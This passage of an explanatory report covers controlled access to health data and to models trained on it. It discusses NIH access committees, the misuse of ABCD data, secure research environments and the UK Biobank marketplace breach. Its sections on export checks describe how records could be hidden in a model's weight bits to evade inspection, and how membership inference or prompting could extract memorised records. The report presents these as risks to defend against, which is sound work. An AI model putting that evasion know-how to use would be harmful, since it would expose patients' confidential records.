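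### Tiers for a health model

When developers cannot be confident of detecting leaks, they can keep the sensitive parts of a project restricted and publish the rest. Delphi-2M, a model that predicts people's risk of more than 1,200 diseases, is released this way. Its developers trained it on the health histories of 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health database.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, openly share their code and a small synthetic dataset generated by the model. They advise using the synthetic data only to test the code. Researchers who want the full model have to apply to UK Biobank, as they would for the original records. Tomas Fitzgerald, one of the developers, told Borfitz (2025), in *GPT Model Could Serve as ‘Early Warning System’ of Disease Risk*, that the restriction was meant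 to safeguard privacy, although he found it "difficult to imagine" that anyone could identify participants from the derived datasets.

Putting the model and the records behind the same gate is sensible here. Training took only one hour on a single graphics processor, so a researcher who already has the records can easily rebuild the model and loses little from the restriction. The gate is also much harder to get around than OpenAI's was, because rebuilding the model requires the records. The restriction burdens outsiders, such as a clinic that wants to test the model on its own patients and has no other reason to apply to UK Biobank.

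Other projects that use UK Biobank's data set different limits on public release. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) describes plans to publish the code for a medical reasoning test and return the test itself to UK Biobank, which will offer it to approved researchers. But *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), which combines UK Biobank's data with many other collections, describes plans to post the trained weights on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. The paper states that the project followed the access conditions of every source.

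A volunteer's data can therefore help train one model that people must apply to use and another that anyone can download. The difference may be justified, since the models learned from different kinds of data and may leak to different degrees, but a volunteer could hardly have predicted it. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* requires the outputs of trained models to follow its guidance on minimum numbers. This requirement protects participants' confidentiality but is hard to enforce once people can download a model.

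Tiers can serve purposes other than privacy. In 2026, scientists proposed sorting biological data into tiers by how much it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so genetic data from a virus could need more protection than data from a person.

### Simulated people

Tiers are harder to design when a model imitates particular people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that simulate 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life, including their family, work and any experience of arrest. The researchers then put each person's answers into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

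The researchers then compared the agents' answers to a standard social survey with the participants' own. Agents that had only demographic facts, such as age and race, gave the same answer 60.4% of the time. Agents that had both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions did so 72.8% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

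An agent can therefore reveal opinions that its subject never mentioned. The interviews answered only about one in ten survey questions, but gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Releasing shorter interviews would not help much either. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of agents that relied on interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

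The researchers originally proposed to open the agents' combined answers to everyone and to review requests for individual answers. Their current terms have three levels:

| What | Who can have it |
|---|---|
| Code, survey questions and combined results | Anyone |
| Each person's de-identified survey answers, and the agents' answers to the same questions | Researchers who apply, for academic use |
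| The interviews, and the agents built from them | No public release and no commercial use |

An approved researcher can check how well each agent predicted its subject without reading the interview. Access to the agents themselves must be restricted because an agent built from an interview has the transcript in its prompt, so anyone with a copy of the agent also has the interview.

After collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. A fourth owns part of it, and a fifth co-founded another company in the same business. Park and colleagues report that Stanford University holds all the data and that the participants' consent allows only academic research. The companies can apply the same method to interviews with other people. But if their founders want to work with the original interviews, someone at Stanford has to distinguish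 their academic research from their commercial work.

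## Access committees and data use agreements

A data access committee often makes these decisions by reviewing applications to use restricted data. Approved applicants work under a data use agreement, a contract that sets what they may do with the data or model. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used this arrangement for genetic data since 2007, and there is now a record of the arrangement's failures.

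### An application to NIH

NIH requires an agreement from scientists who want genetic data from, for example, a study of depression. The lead applicant must be in good standing with their institution, funders and regulators, and must be eligible to do independent research. Students, trainees and postdoctoral fellows therefore cannot apply, although they may work on an approved project under supervision.

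The applicant names her collaborators and her institution's IT director, selects the datasets, and describes her project in one or two paragraphs. NIH posts this description publicly with her name. An official with legal authority to commit her institution must approve the application before the committee can (NIH, 2026). The committee consists of federal employees with relevant expertise and has no seats for the people whose data it handles.

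The committee mainly checks whether the project fits participants' consent. The institution that collected the data has already summarised and certified any limits in the consent forms, and the committee works from that summary. The limits might allow only research on one disease, for example, or exclude companies. If the summary is inaccurate, the committee will check the project against the wrong limits. The committee also considers whether the research could lead to discrimination. NIH may refuse an application for any reason.

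By signing, the institution vouches that the scientist's description is true and accepts responsibility for how she and her staff use the data. They must not try to identify or contact participants, sell the data, or pass it to anyone outside the approved application. They must tell NIH within 24 hours if something goes wrong. Access lasts one year, after which the scientist reports on her work and either renews the project or closes it.

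According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted genomic data in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 190 per working day, and its committees approved around 78% of them. Even though several committees share the work, they have little time to judge whether an applicant's two-paragraph description is sincere.

### What NIH checks after approval

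NIH officials told GAO that they do not proactively audit whether approved users encrypt the data or restrict physical access to their servers. They look into a user's security only when they have reason to suspect a problem. They learn of violations from annual reports, from users who report themselves, and from whistleblowers.

NIH gave GAO details of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were only failures to cite the database in a publication. Seven involved research outside the approved project, and another seven were security breaches, such as a compromised server. In three cases, unapproved people used the data. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases and was still investigating nine in September 2024.

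NIH often imposes no penalty on researchers who report a violation themselves and quickly correct it. This is sensible because the system depends on self-reporting, but the count of 40 omits anyone who kept quiet and was never caught. GAO recommended that NIH start monitoring compliance proactively.

NIH itself was responsible for some failures. An incident table from NIH (2018) includes a software error that let a user download a dataset she was not approved to use. In another case, a committee did not establish whether an applicant who had helped run the original study could already identify its participants.

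NIH can require a corrective plan, end a project, suspend access to all its controlled data, and tell users to destroy their copies, but it can't be sure that they do. These sanctions matter most to people who expect to need NIH's data again, or whose employers do. They have little force against someone who obtained a copy without signing an agreement.

### Contracts for mental-health language data

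Researchers who study the language of mental illness use the same kind of contract to govern access to the CLPsych suicidality data (Reddit posts labelled for suicide risk), PsyTest and MindSET. The MindSET agreement covers models trained on the data as well as the data itself.

Without that extension, the contract would cover only the posts, and a user could keep them secure but still publish a model that has memorised some of them. The hospitals would need similar terms for the psychiatric model, covering retrained versions and saved outputs as well as the original weights. NIH forbids its users to pass on "data derivatives" without permission, and it has a separate rule for generative models.

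Terms on models are harder to enforce than terms on data. If the hospitals found a suspicious model online, they would have to show that someone had built it from their model. The owners of a forum dataset would have to show that a model had learned from the posts in it, and membership inference is often too weak on language models to prove this.

A committee also has less information when a project uses forum posts. People who wrote on Reddit about wanting to die did not sign a consent form, so the committee has no record of which uses they would accept. Removing usernames gives them limited protection, because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence online and may find the original post.

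### The misuse of data from 20,000 children

In *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, a New York Times investigation, McIntire (2026) describes how a small group got around NIH's safeguards. The data came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has collected brain scans, clinical tests and DNA from more than 11,000 children, and the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, which gathered similar information from about 9,500.

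In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked NIH for the Philadelphia data, saying he was studying differences between men and women in brain size and cognitive ability. A month earlier John Fuerst, a graduate student working with him, had written in an email that this topic would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying racial disparities in intelligence. The group believed NIH would not approve research on race and intelligence. The emails emerged in a lawsuit Pesta later brought against his university.

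NIH approved the request. Pesta and Fuerst analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home. To predict the children's skin colour, Pesta uploaded genetic data to a foreign laboratory without NIH's approval. In August 2019 the two men and two co-authors published a paper in an online journal that Pesta edited. The paper, which did not concern differences between men and women, claimed that among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry were more intelligent, and that genes were probably the reason.

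A month later NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the Philadelphia data and began an investigation. About a year later, while the investigation was still open, the agency approved his request for the ABCD data. NIH did not respond when McIntire asked why. In 2021 it accused Pesta of misusing the Philadelphia data and suspended him from its repositories for three years, a harsher penalty than any it had given before. Cleveland State fired him the following year.

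Pesta denies misleading NIH and says his research is sound. When he sued over his dismissal, a federal judge ruled that the university had fired him for misconduct with restricted data, not for the content of his research. An appeals court affirmed the decision.

After the suspension, Fuerst and his colleagues kept publishing papers that cited the ABCD data, with co-authors who were themselves ineligible to use it. Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed the data, but he could not say for certain whether Fuerst had made a copy. The group has produced at least 16 papers that claim biological evidence for racial differences in intelligence.

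Mainstream geneticists reject this work as biased and unscientific. One paper ranked ethnic groups by IQ with as few as 17 children in a group, and the 2019 paper's only measure of a family's social position was the parents' education. The claims have still spread. One social media post with a chart citing the ABCD Study got 670,000 views, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok have cited some of the papers when users asked about race and intelligence.

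The ABCD Study's lead investigators condemned the misuse in the *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* and stressed that no names, addresses, phone numbers or birthdays had been released. The study's published answers for families describe the episode as improper sharing, access and analysis rather than a breach of confidentiality.

The investigators had known about the papers and decided not to tell families, because they feared causing distress and drawing more attention to the claims. Parents and participants told McIntire that they deserved to hear about the misuse from the investigators. The families have the stronger case, since the study was still collecting data and families who didn't know about the misuse could not consider it when deciding whether to stay.

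### Why removing names did not help

The investigators' statement about names and addresses is consistent with everything McIntire reported, but the harm did not depend on knowing who any child was. Pesta's group needed test scores, scans and DNA from many children, along with each child's race or ancestry. Because the group's conclusions were about whole populations, those conclusions could stigmatise a Black child who had never taken part in either study.

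Stronger de-identification would not have changed this. Deleting the racial labels would have achieved little, because DNA also indicates ancestry. Deleting the DNA as well would have ruined the data for much legitimate research, including work on why some illnesses are more common in certain populations. Differential privacy would not have helped either, because it is designed to preserve patterns across large groups.

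Only the committee's judgement of the project's purpose remained. NIH's agreement does address group harm by having users declare that they know of no significant potential for harm, for instance through stigma, to participants or the populations they belong to. But a committee that reads only the application depends on the applicant's honesty.

An access committee reviews only the people named in the application. British authorities denied Emil Kirkegaard, a co-author of the 2019 paper, and his European colleagues access to the country's genetic repository because they were "not bona fide researchers". In the United States, the group got the data through an eligible professor.

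Judging the purpose of research also requires deciding who sets the standard. Adam Candeub, the top lawyer at the US Federal Communications Commission, has compared NIH's discouragement of stigmatising research to the persecution of Galileo. In early 2025, NIH removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatising research in the access guidelines for one large genetic database. Derrington warns in *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust* that a system for judging researchers and their questions is vulnerable to bias and political change.

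A vague rule about stigma is a serious weakness because officials could use it to block a study of how discrimination affects health. But NIH did not need such a rule to act against Pesta. He had sent the data to an unapproved laboratory and used it for a project he had not described, and both would break the agreement whatever the subject of the research.

Derrington suggests making researchers work inside a central computing system and letting them download little or no data. This would have made it much harder for the group to keep a copy of the data after NIH withdrew access, but not much harder to write the first paper.

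### The cost of tighter security

Researchers who want ABCD data now have to take training in responsible use, pass a test and belong to an approved institution. NIH also excludes people who have previously misused data. It is unclear whether that rule would have stopped Pesta's second application, because NIH had not yet finished investigating him.

A more expensive change came from NIST SP 800-171, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's security standard for handling sensitive information. Since January 25, 2025, institutions that store NIH's controlled genomic data have had to attest that their systems meet it. The ABCD Study's *NIST security compliance update* (2025) applies the requirement to all the study's controlled data, including non-genetic data. In February 2026 NIH extended it to users of every repository on its controlled-access list, according to the University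 of North Dakota's *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repositories (CADRs)*. NIH (2025) presents its wider security programme largely as protection against foreign adversaries.

Many universities were not ready for NIH's updated security requirements. COGR, an association of research universities, had asked NIH to postpone the start date, according to its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025). In October 2025, Wake Forest paused access to NIH's controlled data while it worked through 110 security controls (Wake Forest CTSI, *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance*, 2025).

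*New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026, Science) describes how the rules affected Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville. He wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from the ABCD Study, but his university had no servers that met the rules. His group lost access for two months before finding a limited, temporary workaround, and his research has slowed while he is working towards tenure.

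NIH also plans to let researchers at institutions without compliant systems analyse the data on NIH's own platform. According to the ABCD Study's *Data Sharing* page, a security review has delayed the platform option's launch from spring to fall 2026.

The standard addresses the real problems of theft and careless storage. Security breaches made up seven of the 40 violations that NIH described to GAO. The standard would also have prohibited the computer in Pesta's home. But someone who ignores the other terms of an agreement may ignore this one too, and encryption does not prevent misleading applications. Checking identities would have done more to stop a researcher in China who obtained ABCD data in 2024 by faking an affiliation with an American university, an incident that McIntire also uncovered.

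Figures on how long NIH's committees take to approve a request are hard to find, but the barriers to access are clearer. Junior researchers need a senior colleague to apply for them, and patient groups and independent scholars have no institution to sign the agreement. Universities that cannot afford compliant servers have to wait for the alternative route.

Access can also depend on the country of the researcher's institution. In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject new requests from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Researchers in these countries had made about 7% of requests in fiscal year 2023, almost all from China, and committees had approved them at about the same rate as other requests. At that rate, the ban blocks roughly 2,600 approvals a year. NIH officials said that none of the 40 confirmed violations involved these countries, but that reviewing their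 applications took too much work and new national security rules might soon have forced NIH to cut off access anyway.

### The draft policy of December 2025

In December 2025 NIH (2025) proposed a Controlled-Access Data Policy that would extend these restrictions to much of the human data its grants produce. The draft covers genomic and related data, personal health data, individual records from clinical trials, biometric identifiers, precise locations, and images of the face or head. Psychiatric notes collected with an NIH grant would presumably count as personal health data.

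Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. Otherwise they would have to use a repository that reviews each request in advance, verifies the applicant's identity, restricts sharing with the six countries, and meets a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171. A repository that only asks users to register would not qualify. Data that researchers have already shared could stay open.

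NIH stopped taking comments on the policy on March 18, 2026, and had not finalised it by November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes.

Some of the strongest objections came from ABCD Study researchers, who told The Transmitter that the draft policy would cover nearly all NIH-funded research on people, whether or not anyone could be identified (*Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human-data access policy*, 2026). They estimated that making repositories compliant could cost each institution hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and expected early-career scientists and poorer universities to suffer most. They would prefer requirements that rise with the risk of re-identification.

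Anita Jwa, who works on the open brain-imaging platform OpenNeuro, also called the draft disproportionate. She cited a recent simulation suggesting that software is less likely than researchers had thought to recognise people from scans with the face removed.

These critics are probably right that one security standard does not suit so many kinds of data. But a system based only on re-identification risk would have rated the ABCD data as fairly safe, since it contained no direct identifiers. The draft lists group harm and discrimination as reasons to restrict data, but only when researchers assess types of data that it does not already cover. It leaves reviewers to detect false accounts of a project's purpose, which is the harder problem.

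### How risk grows with the number of users

Even a careful committee approves some people who will break the rules, and the chance of this grows with each approval. Suppose every approved user has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious breach, independently of the others. The chance that one user causes no breach is 0.999, so the chance that none of n users does is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

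1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Approved users | Chance of at least one breach | Average number of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 10 |

The 0.1% is an assumption, and NIH's records are too incomplete to replace it with a measured rate. McIntire found at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which someone improperly released data, used it for unapproved purposes or left it vulnerable to theft. NIH says it approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, which gives about one known incident per 1,460 approvals, or 0.07%. But one person can make many requests, some incidents were minor, and others must have gone unnoticed. GAO's figures also imply about 36,800 approvals in 2023 alone, so NIH and GAO may be counting different things.

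Users often share weaknesses, so their breaches are not always independent. If 1,000 users all keep their data on one system that has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of any breach is 0.1%, compared with 63% if each user had an independent 0.1% risk. But a failure of the shared system exposes all 1,000 copies, so the average number of breaches is one in both cases. People can also fail together, as Pesta's group did when several others used one member's access. Kirkegaard suggested that Pesta submit misleading proposals for further datasets.

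The calculation also treats every user as equally risky. If 990 of the 1,000 users pose no risk and the other ten each have a 10% chance of causing a breach, the average is still 0.1% and the chance of at least one breach is about 65%. A committee that identified and rejected five of those ten would reduce the chance to 41%, whereas rejecting five users at random would make almost no difference.

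The risk also grows with time. If each user has a 0.1% chance of a breach per year, 1,000 users who keep their data for five years have a 99.3% chance of at least one breach. Ending their access after a year would reduce this only if they actually delete their copies.

The formula also leaves out the size of a breach. A user might lose a laptop that nobody ever opens, or might post the whole psychiatric model online. Once the model was public, the hospitals would gain little by rejecting the next applicant, who could download it anyway.

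## Secure research environments and the checks on models leaving them

A secure research environment keeps sensitive data on computers that its operator controls. Researchers connect to them remotely, and staff inspect anything the researchers want to take out. Because approved users never receive a copy of the data, they cannot lose it with a laptop or keep it after the project ends. Staff have long experience of inspecting tables and graphs but much less of inspecting trained models, which can contain patients' details in a form that nobody can read.

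### The Five Safes

British environments usually organise their rules under five headings, known as the Five Safes. The version below comes from DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), the main product of the GRAIMatter research project.

| Heading | What it requires | For the psychiatric notes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Researchers have training and authorisation | Each researcher takes a course and signs a declaration |
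| Safe projects | The data's owners approve the project, which must benefit the public | The hospitals accept a study of relapse and reject one on insurance pricing |
| Safe settings | The computing system prevents unauthorised use | Researchers have no internet access and cannot copy text out |
| Safe data | Records are de-identified and limited to what the project needs | Researchers see five years of notes without names |
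| Safe outputs | Staff screen everything before it leaves | Staff examine each table, graph and model |

A researcher in the relapse study would log in from her own laptop and see a desktop that runs on the hospitals' computers. She could read the notes, write code and train a model there, but she could not open a website or paste a paragraph into an email. She would also have to keep anyone else from seeing her screen. To take out a result, she would move the file to an export area, often called an airlock, and wait for staff to check it. They would normally release only summaries, such as a trend or an average.

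### Tables and weights

Suppose a researcher asks to export a table of diagnoses by district. If it shows one person with schizophrenia in a small village, the neighbours may know who that is, so staff set a minimum count and remove anything below it. They also check that readers cannot work out the missing number. If the table shows 40 patients in total, 21 with depression and 17 with anxiety, the blank cell for schizophrenia must be 2. UK Biobank (2026) therefore tells researchers to recalculate totals without the removed counts.

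Staff have no such rule for a file of weights. A language model may have 7 billion weights, and usually no single one corresponds to a patient. DARE UK describes how checking gets harder as models become more complex. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, and a checker with enough time can confirm that no branch ends with just one person. A random forest combines many trees, so someone who shares a branch with other people in every tree may still be the only person with that combination of branches. Some other models, including those that predict by finding the most similar past patients, store actual records in the file.

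A dishonest researcher could also hide records in the weights. Changing the last binary digit of each weight usually has little effect on a model's answers, and the last digits of 7 billion weights can hold 875 megabytes, enough for more than a thousand words about each of the hospitals' 100,000 patients. Because the model would still behave normally, it could pass any test based on asking it questions.

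The GRAIMatter researchers had earlier interviewed staff at 14 British and six foreign research environments and found that none had a mature process for checking models. They also searched the literature for data breaches caused by trained models and found none, which they attributed to how new the practice was.

### From the project plan to the export decision

GRAIMatter's recommended checks start before anyone trains a model. The researchers and the environment's staff agree on a type of model and a way to protect it, and include both in the application for approval. Whoever is legally responsible for the data decides how vulnerable a model may be before staff must refuse to release it. Staff also set aside some patients' records that the researchers never see.

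The project developed safe wrappers, software that fits around two common machine-learning libraries, scikit-learn and TensorFlow. A researcher can train her model much as she normally would. The wrapper warns her if her settings are likely to produce a vulnerable model, and it can run privacy attacks automatically. It also detects whether she has altered important parts of the model between training it and asking to export it, which makes it harder to hide data in it. Staff receive a report on all these checks.

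For models that are likely to memorise records, GRAIMatter recommends training on grouped data or using differential privacy. If the researchers choose differential privacy, staff should pick the number that starts the random noise generator, because a researcher who knew it could recreate the noise and subtract it.

When the researcher asks to export her model, staff run it on the records they set aside and see whether it performs as she described. They check that the file is of an accepted type and much smaller than the training data, since a file of similar size could contain the whole dataset. They read her code for signs of hidden data. They then attack the model, mainly with membership and attribute inference, and compare the results for patients in the training data with those for patients whose records they set aside.

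The GRAIMatter team tested its attacks on several types of model trained on medical images, health records and administrative data, and identified settings that researchers should avoid. It also had promising results in predicting before training which models would be vulnerable, which could greatly reduce the computing an environment needs. But the team had analysed worst cases, and left trials in working environments to establish which checks are necessary. If most real models turn out to be low-risk, staff with modest training could do simple checks and call in an expert only occasionally.

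Several of the same researchers have since turned this work into a fuller procedure. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a project into six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of the framework's 28 statements is assigned to a role, such as the researcher or the environment's operator, and ranked by whether that person must, should or could follow it. The ranking lets staff at a small environment do the essential work first.

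RELEASE-AI also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe a leak would be. A model that forecasts bed occupancy from daily ward totals would presumably need little checking, because an attacker would gain almost nothing. A leak from the psychiatric model would be severe whoever received the model, but an attack is less likely if only two partner clinics can use it than if anyone can download it. Likelihood is harder for staff to judge than severity, because there are few or no known attacks on released medical models and staff may never detect the attacks that do happen.

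### Refusal, a query service or a contract

After the tests, staff can refuse the export, allow it under a contract, or keep the model behind a query service. In one of GRAIMatter's worked examples, researchers want to release a model that predicts whether patients admitted to hospital will survive. The output checkers notice that the file contains some patients' records and refuse, so the researchers have to find another approach. In other cases, researchers may only have to retrain the model, though this can take several expensive attempts.

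Staff may allow a query service for a model they would not release as a file. GRAIMatter considers a secure web service safer than building the model into software that limits the number of queries, because users can more easily hack software on their own machines. It also recommends that an outside party test these limits.

If staff approve the export, they add the model and its restrictions to a public register. The model's users accept a licence that allows only the approved purpose and forbids attempts to extract personal data. These terms are no easier to enforce than the contracts that NIH uses, so the licence is a poor substitute for testing the model.

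### What the tests can miss

Tests based on records set aside from training need many patients. If the hospitals set aside the records of 1,000 patients, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is one patient, so the result at that rate would depend on whichever of the 1,000 happened to look most like a patient in the training data. Setting aside 10,000 patients would give a more reliable result, but the hospitals would lose a tenth of their training data. A study of a rare disease may have only a few hundred patients in total.

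DARE UK advises staff not to rely on average scores, which can hide the few highly exposed patients that Knolle and colleagues found. But finding those patients required training 200 models per dataset, and few environments could train that many language models.

Some of the simpler checks do not suit language models either. For example, staff cannot require the model to be much smaller than its training data. If the hospitals hold about 10,000 words on each patient, all the notes together take up roughly 6 gigabytes, while a model with 7 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes.

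GRAIMatter's recommendations also cover only models trained entirely on data inside the environment, not models first trained elsewhere and then adapted. Most developers would build the psychiatric model by fine-tuning a public language model, so an attacker could compare the two versions to see what the notes had changed. The hospitals would therefore need tests beyond those in the 2022 recommendations.

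### UK Biobank's downloads

UK Biobank says it has followed the Five Safes for years, but it long gave two of them a weaker meaning. When it opened to researchers in 2012, "safe settings" meant that institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure, and "safe outputs" meant that UK Biobank reviewed their publications. Researchers downloaded de-identified records to their own computers, and by mid-2024 people on more than 4,000 projects had done so.

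UK Biobank opened a secure platform to all researchers in 2021. At first, researchers had to use it only for whole-genome data, which was too large to download conveniently. In mid-2024, UK Biobank decided that nearly all research would have to take place there. It let existing projects keep their copies of the data until their contracts ended, the last of them in April 2027.

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their computer code, and some researchers had already uploaded participants' data from their downloaded copies along with it. UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022. It has had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants.

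In March 2026 the Guardian reported on these exposures and showed that it could identify a volunteer's record from two easily known facts about her. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, replied in a message to participants that the volunteer had given the newspaper her own health information and that nobody had been identified unwillingly. He said there had been no data breach and no failure of UK Biobank's approach to confidentiality. He also said UK Biobank had responded to the uploads with compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication, and daily automated searches of code websites.

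Collins is right that the newspaper needed matching information from another source. The volunteer's consent made the test ethical, but the match did not depend on it, since a relative, an employer or a former partner might know the same two facts. Rocher and Morley point out that UK law does not treat data as safe just because it lacks names, and that the regulator's guidance counts it as personal data if someone could identify people with public resources and ordinary investigation. One successful match does not show how many of the 500,000 participants are as easy to find. UK Biobank's own reviewers later concluded that the evidence on re-identification risk was weak and recommended commissioning research.

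### The listings on Alibaba's marketplace

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Staff found more than 160 listings that looked relevant, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one described health data on all 500,000 people in the study.

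UK Biobank set up an Oversight Committee, which published its findings in June. Staff traced the largest listing to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital using screenshots from the seller. The hospital's lead researcher said that a postgraduate student who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's account, exported data and offered it for sale. A temporary employee at Tongji Hospital had done much the same. The third case is still unclear. A screenshot in the listing came from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller had gone to a project in Shanghai.

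These records came from the secure platform, not from the old downloads. UK Biobank had marked its original files as non-downloadable, but researchers could still export their own results without anyone checking them first. The committee believes the people involved modified the data and then exported it as if it were an analysis. The platform's provider looked for suspicious downloads only afterwards, and UK Biobank's internet searches had not found any of the listings.

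The campaign group medConfidential had raised this problem a month earlier in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), which observes that the platform seemed to operate without output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. UK Biobank also knew that it needed output checks. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until the checks were in place, but participants' hospital diagnoses were already there without them.

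Alibaba removed the listings and now searches automatically for new ones. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but says it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and could rarely verify them. It banned four hospitals: Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang, and China-Japan Union, which was a partner in the Beijing project.

UK Biobank told participants about the breach, whereas the ABCD Study's investigators had kept quiet about the misuse of their data. But UK Biobank sent its emails and letters between April 28 and May 7, and many participants first learned of the listings from the news. The last letters went out two weeks after a minister announced the breach in Parliament. The committee found that this delay caused more dissatisfaction among participants than anything else.

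### Closing the platform and checking exports

UK Biobank suspended all access to the platform on April 23. Collins told participants that UK Biobank would strictly limit the size of exported files, monitor exports daily, and have an automated checking system around the end of the year.

A size limit makes it harder to take out large tables, but it cannot distinguish a dataset from a model. A model with two million four-byte weights takes up 8 megabytes, and so does a table with 16 one-byte codes for each of 500,000 people. A limit low enough to block the table would also block the model, and someone could still take the table out in small pieces over time.

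The Oversight Committee went further and said the platform should stay closed until UK Biobank could check what was in the files, probably by hand at first. Its timetable had the airlock ready by November 2026 and an AI system for judging the files added between April and June 2027.

The reopening has taken much longer than planned. UK Biobank first told researchers to expect access in early May, then planned a phased return from September, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that on October 22 Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users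 Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on December 16 about the staged reopening and what they may export from the platform.

UK Biobank reported the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, on April 17. The regulator's criminal investigators also began to examine whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence. Both enquiries were open in June, and the regulator does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

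MedConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* calls the committee's report "neither comprehensive nor forensic". Most of the committee's members did already hold roles at UK Biobank, including the chairs of its access and ethics committees. Even so, the committee was frank about the missing export checks, which is the most important fact in the case.

### Which failures checked exports would stop

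The committee expects that a repeat of the incident "should no longer be possible" once the checks are in place. That is reasonable for bulk exports of tables, but several of the other failures would remain.

| Failure | Would a secure environment with checked exports stop it? |
|---|---|
| Researchers publish participants' data along with their code | Yes, if they never had a copy of the data |
| Someone borrows a colleague's account and exports records | It would stop the export but not the login |
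| Someone shares a screenshot of records | No |
| Old downloads remain on researchers' computers | No |
| A model leaves with memorised records | Only if staff test models as well as tables |
| An approved researcher misrepresents the purpose of a study | No |

In the 2026 case, one screenshot appeared in the listing that UK Biobank traced to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, and another, from a project at Soochow University, appeared in a Chinese company's training materials. One image of a screen is enough to expose a particular person. Stealing a large dataset this way would be slow, since copying 500,000 records at 50 people per image would take 10,000 images.

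Data downloaded before the change in 2024 is a bigger problem. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download it, and around 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it. UK Biobank can audit the institutions under its contracts, and the committee wants it to, but an auditor can hardly prove that nobody kept a copy.

The committee sees a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records into reproducing them, and it asks for an urgent review. Its report describes the automated checker as a way to find participants' records in files of results, but software that looks for rows of data would not recognise those records in a file of model weights. UK Biobank will therefore also need to run attack tests like GRAIMatter's on models.

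Export checks do little to stop a study with a harmful purpose, because a harmful conclusion about a whole population can pass every check for small counts. Rocher and Morley report that in 2024, members of a group that promotes racist pseudoscience claimed on film to have obtained UK Biobank data. A secure environment could at least have logged what the group did, which would help staff expose a false application sooner. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that such logs protect people only if an institution is responsible for acting on them, and that oversight must continue after a committee grants access.

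### The costs

The government now expects more organisations to work this way. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, guidance on access to genomic data that centres on the Five Safes. Organisations that follow it will need money for computers and for people to check exports.

UK Biobank received £20 million from Wellcome, a British research charity, to set up its platform. It estimates that checking exports by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 350 of the 28,582 researchers on its mailing list in April. It therefore wants an automated system, although such a system will make mistakes, letting records out if it is too lenient and leaving staff to review blocked results if it is too strict.

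Checking a model costs more than checking a table, because staff need machine learning expertise, and computing time to run attacks. GRAIMatter recommends that environments charge researchers for this work or share a group of experts instead of each hiring its own. Charging is fair to the organisations that run the environments but favours well-funded teams. Researchers who protect a model also have to train an unprotected version inside the environment to measure how much accuracy they have lost.

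Researchers also depend on the operator's software. Scientists who study medical images objected to UK Biobank's move to the platform because it lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank let some projects continue to download data. About 200 institutions have such exemptions. A platform can help other researchers, because a university that cannot afford its own secure servers can use the operator's. Few universities could store the genomes of 500,000 people.

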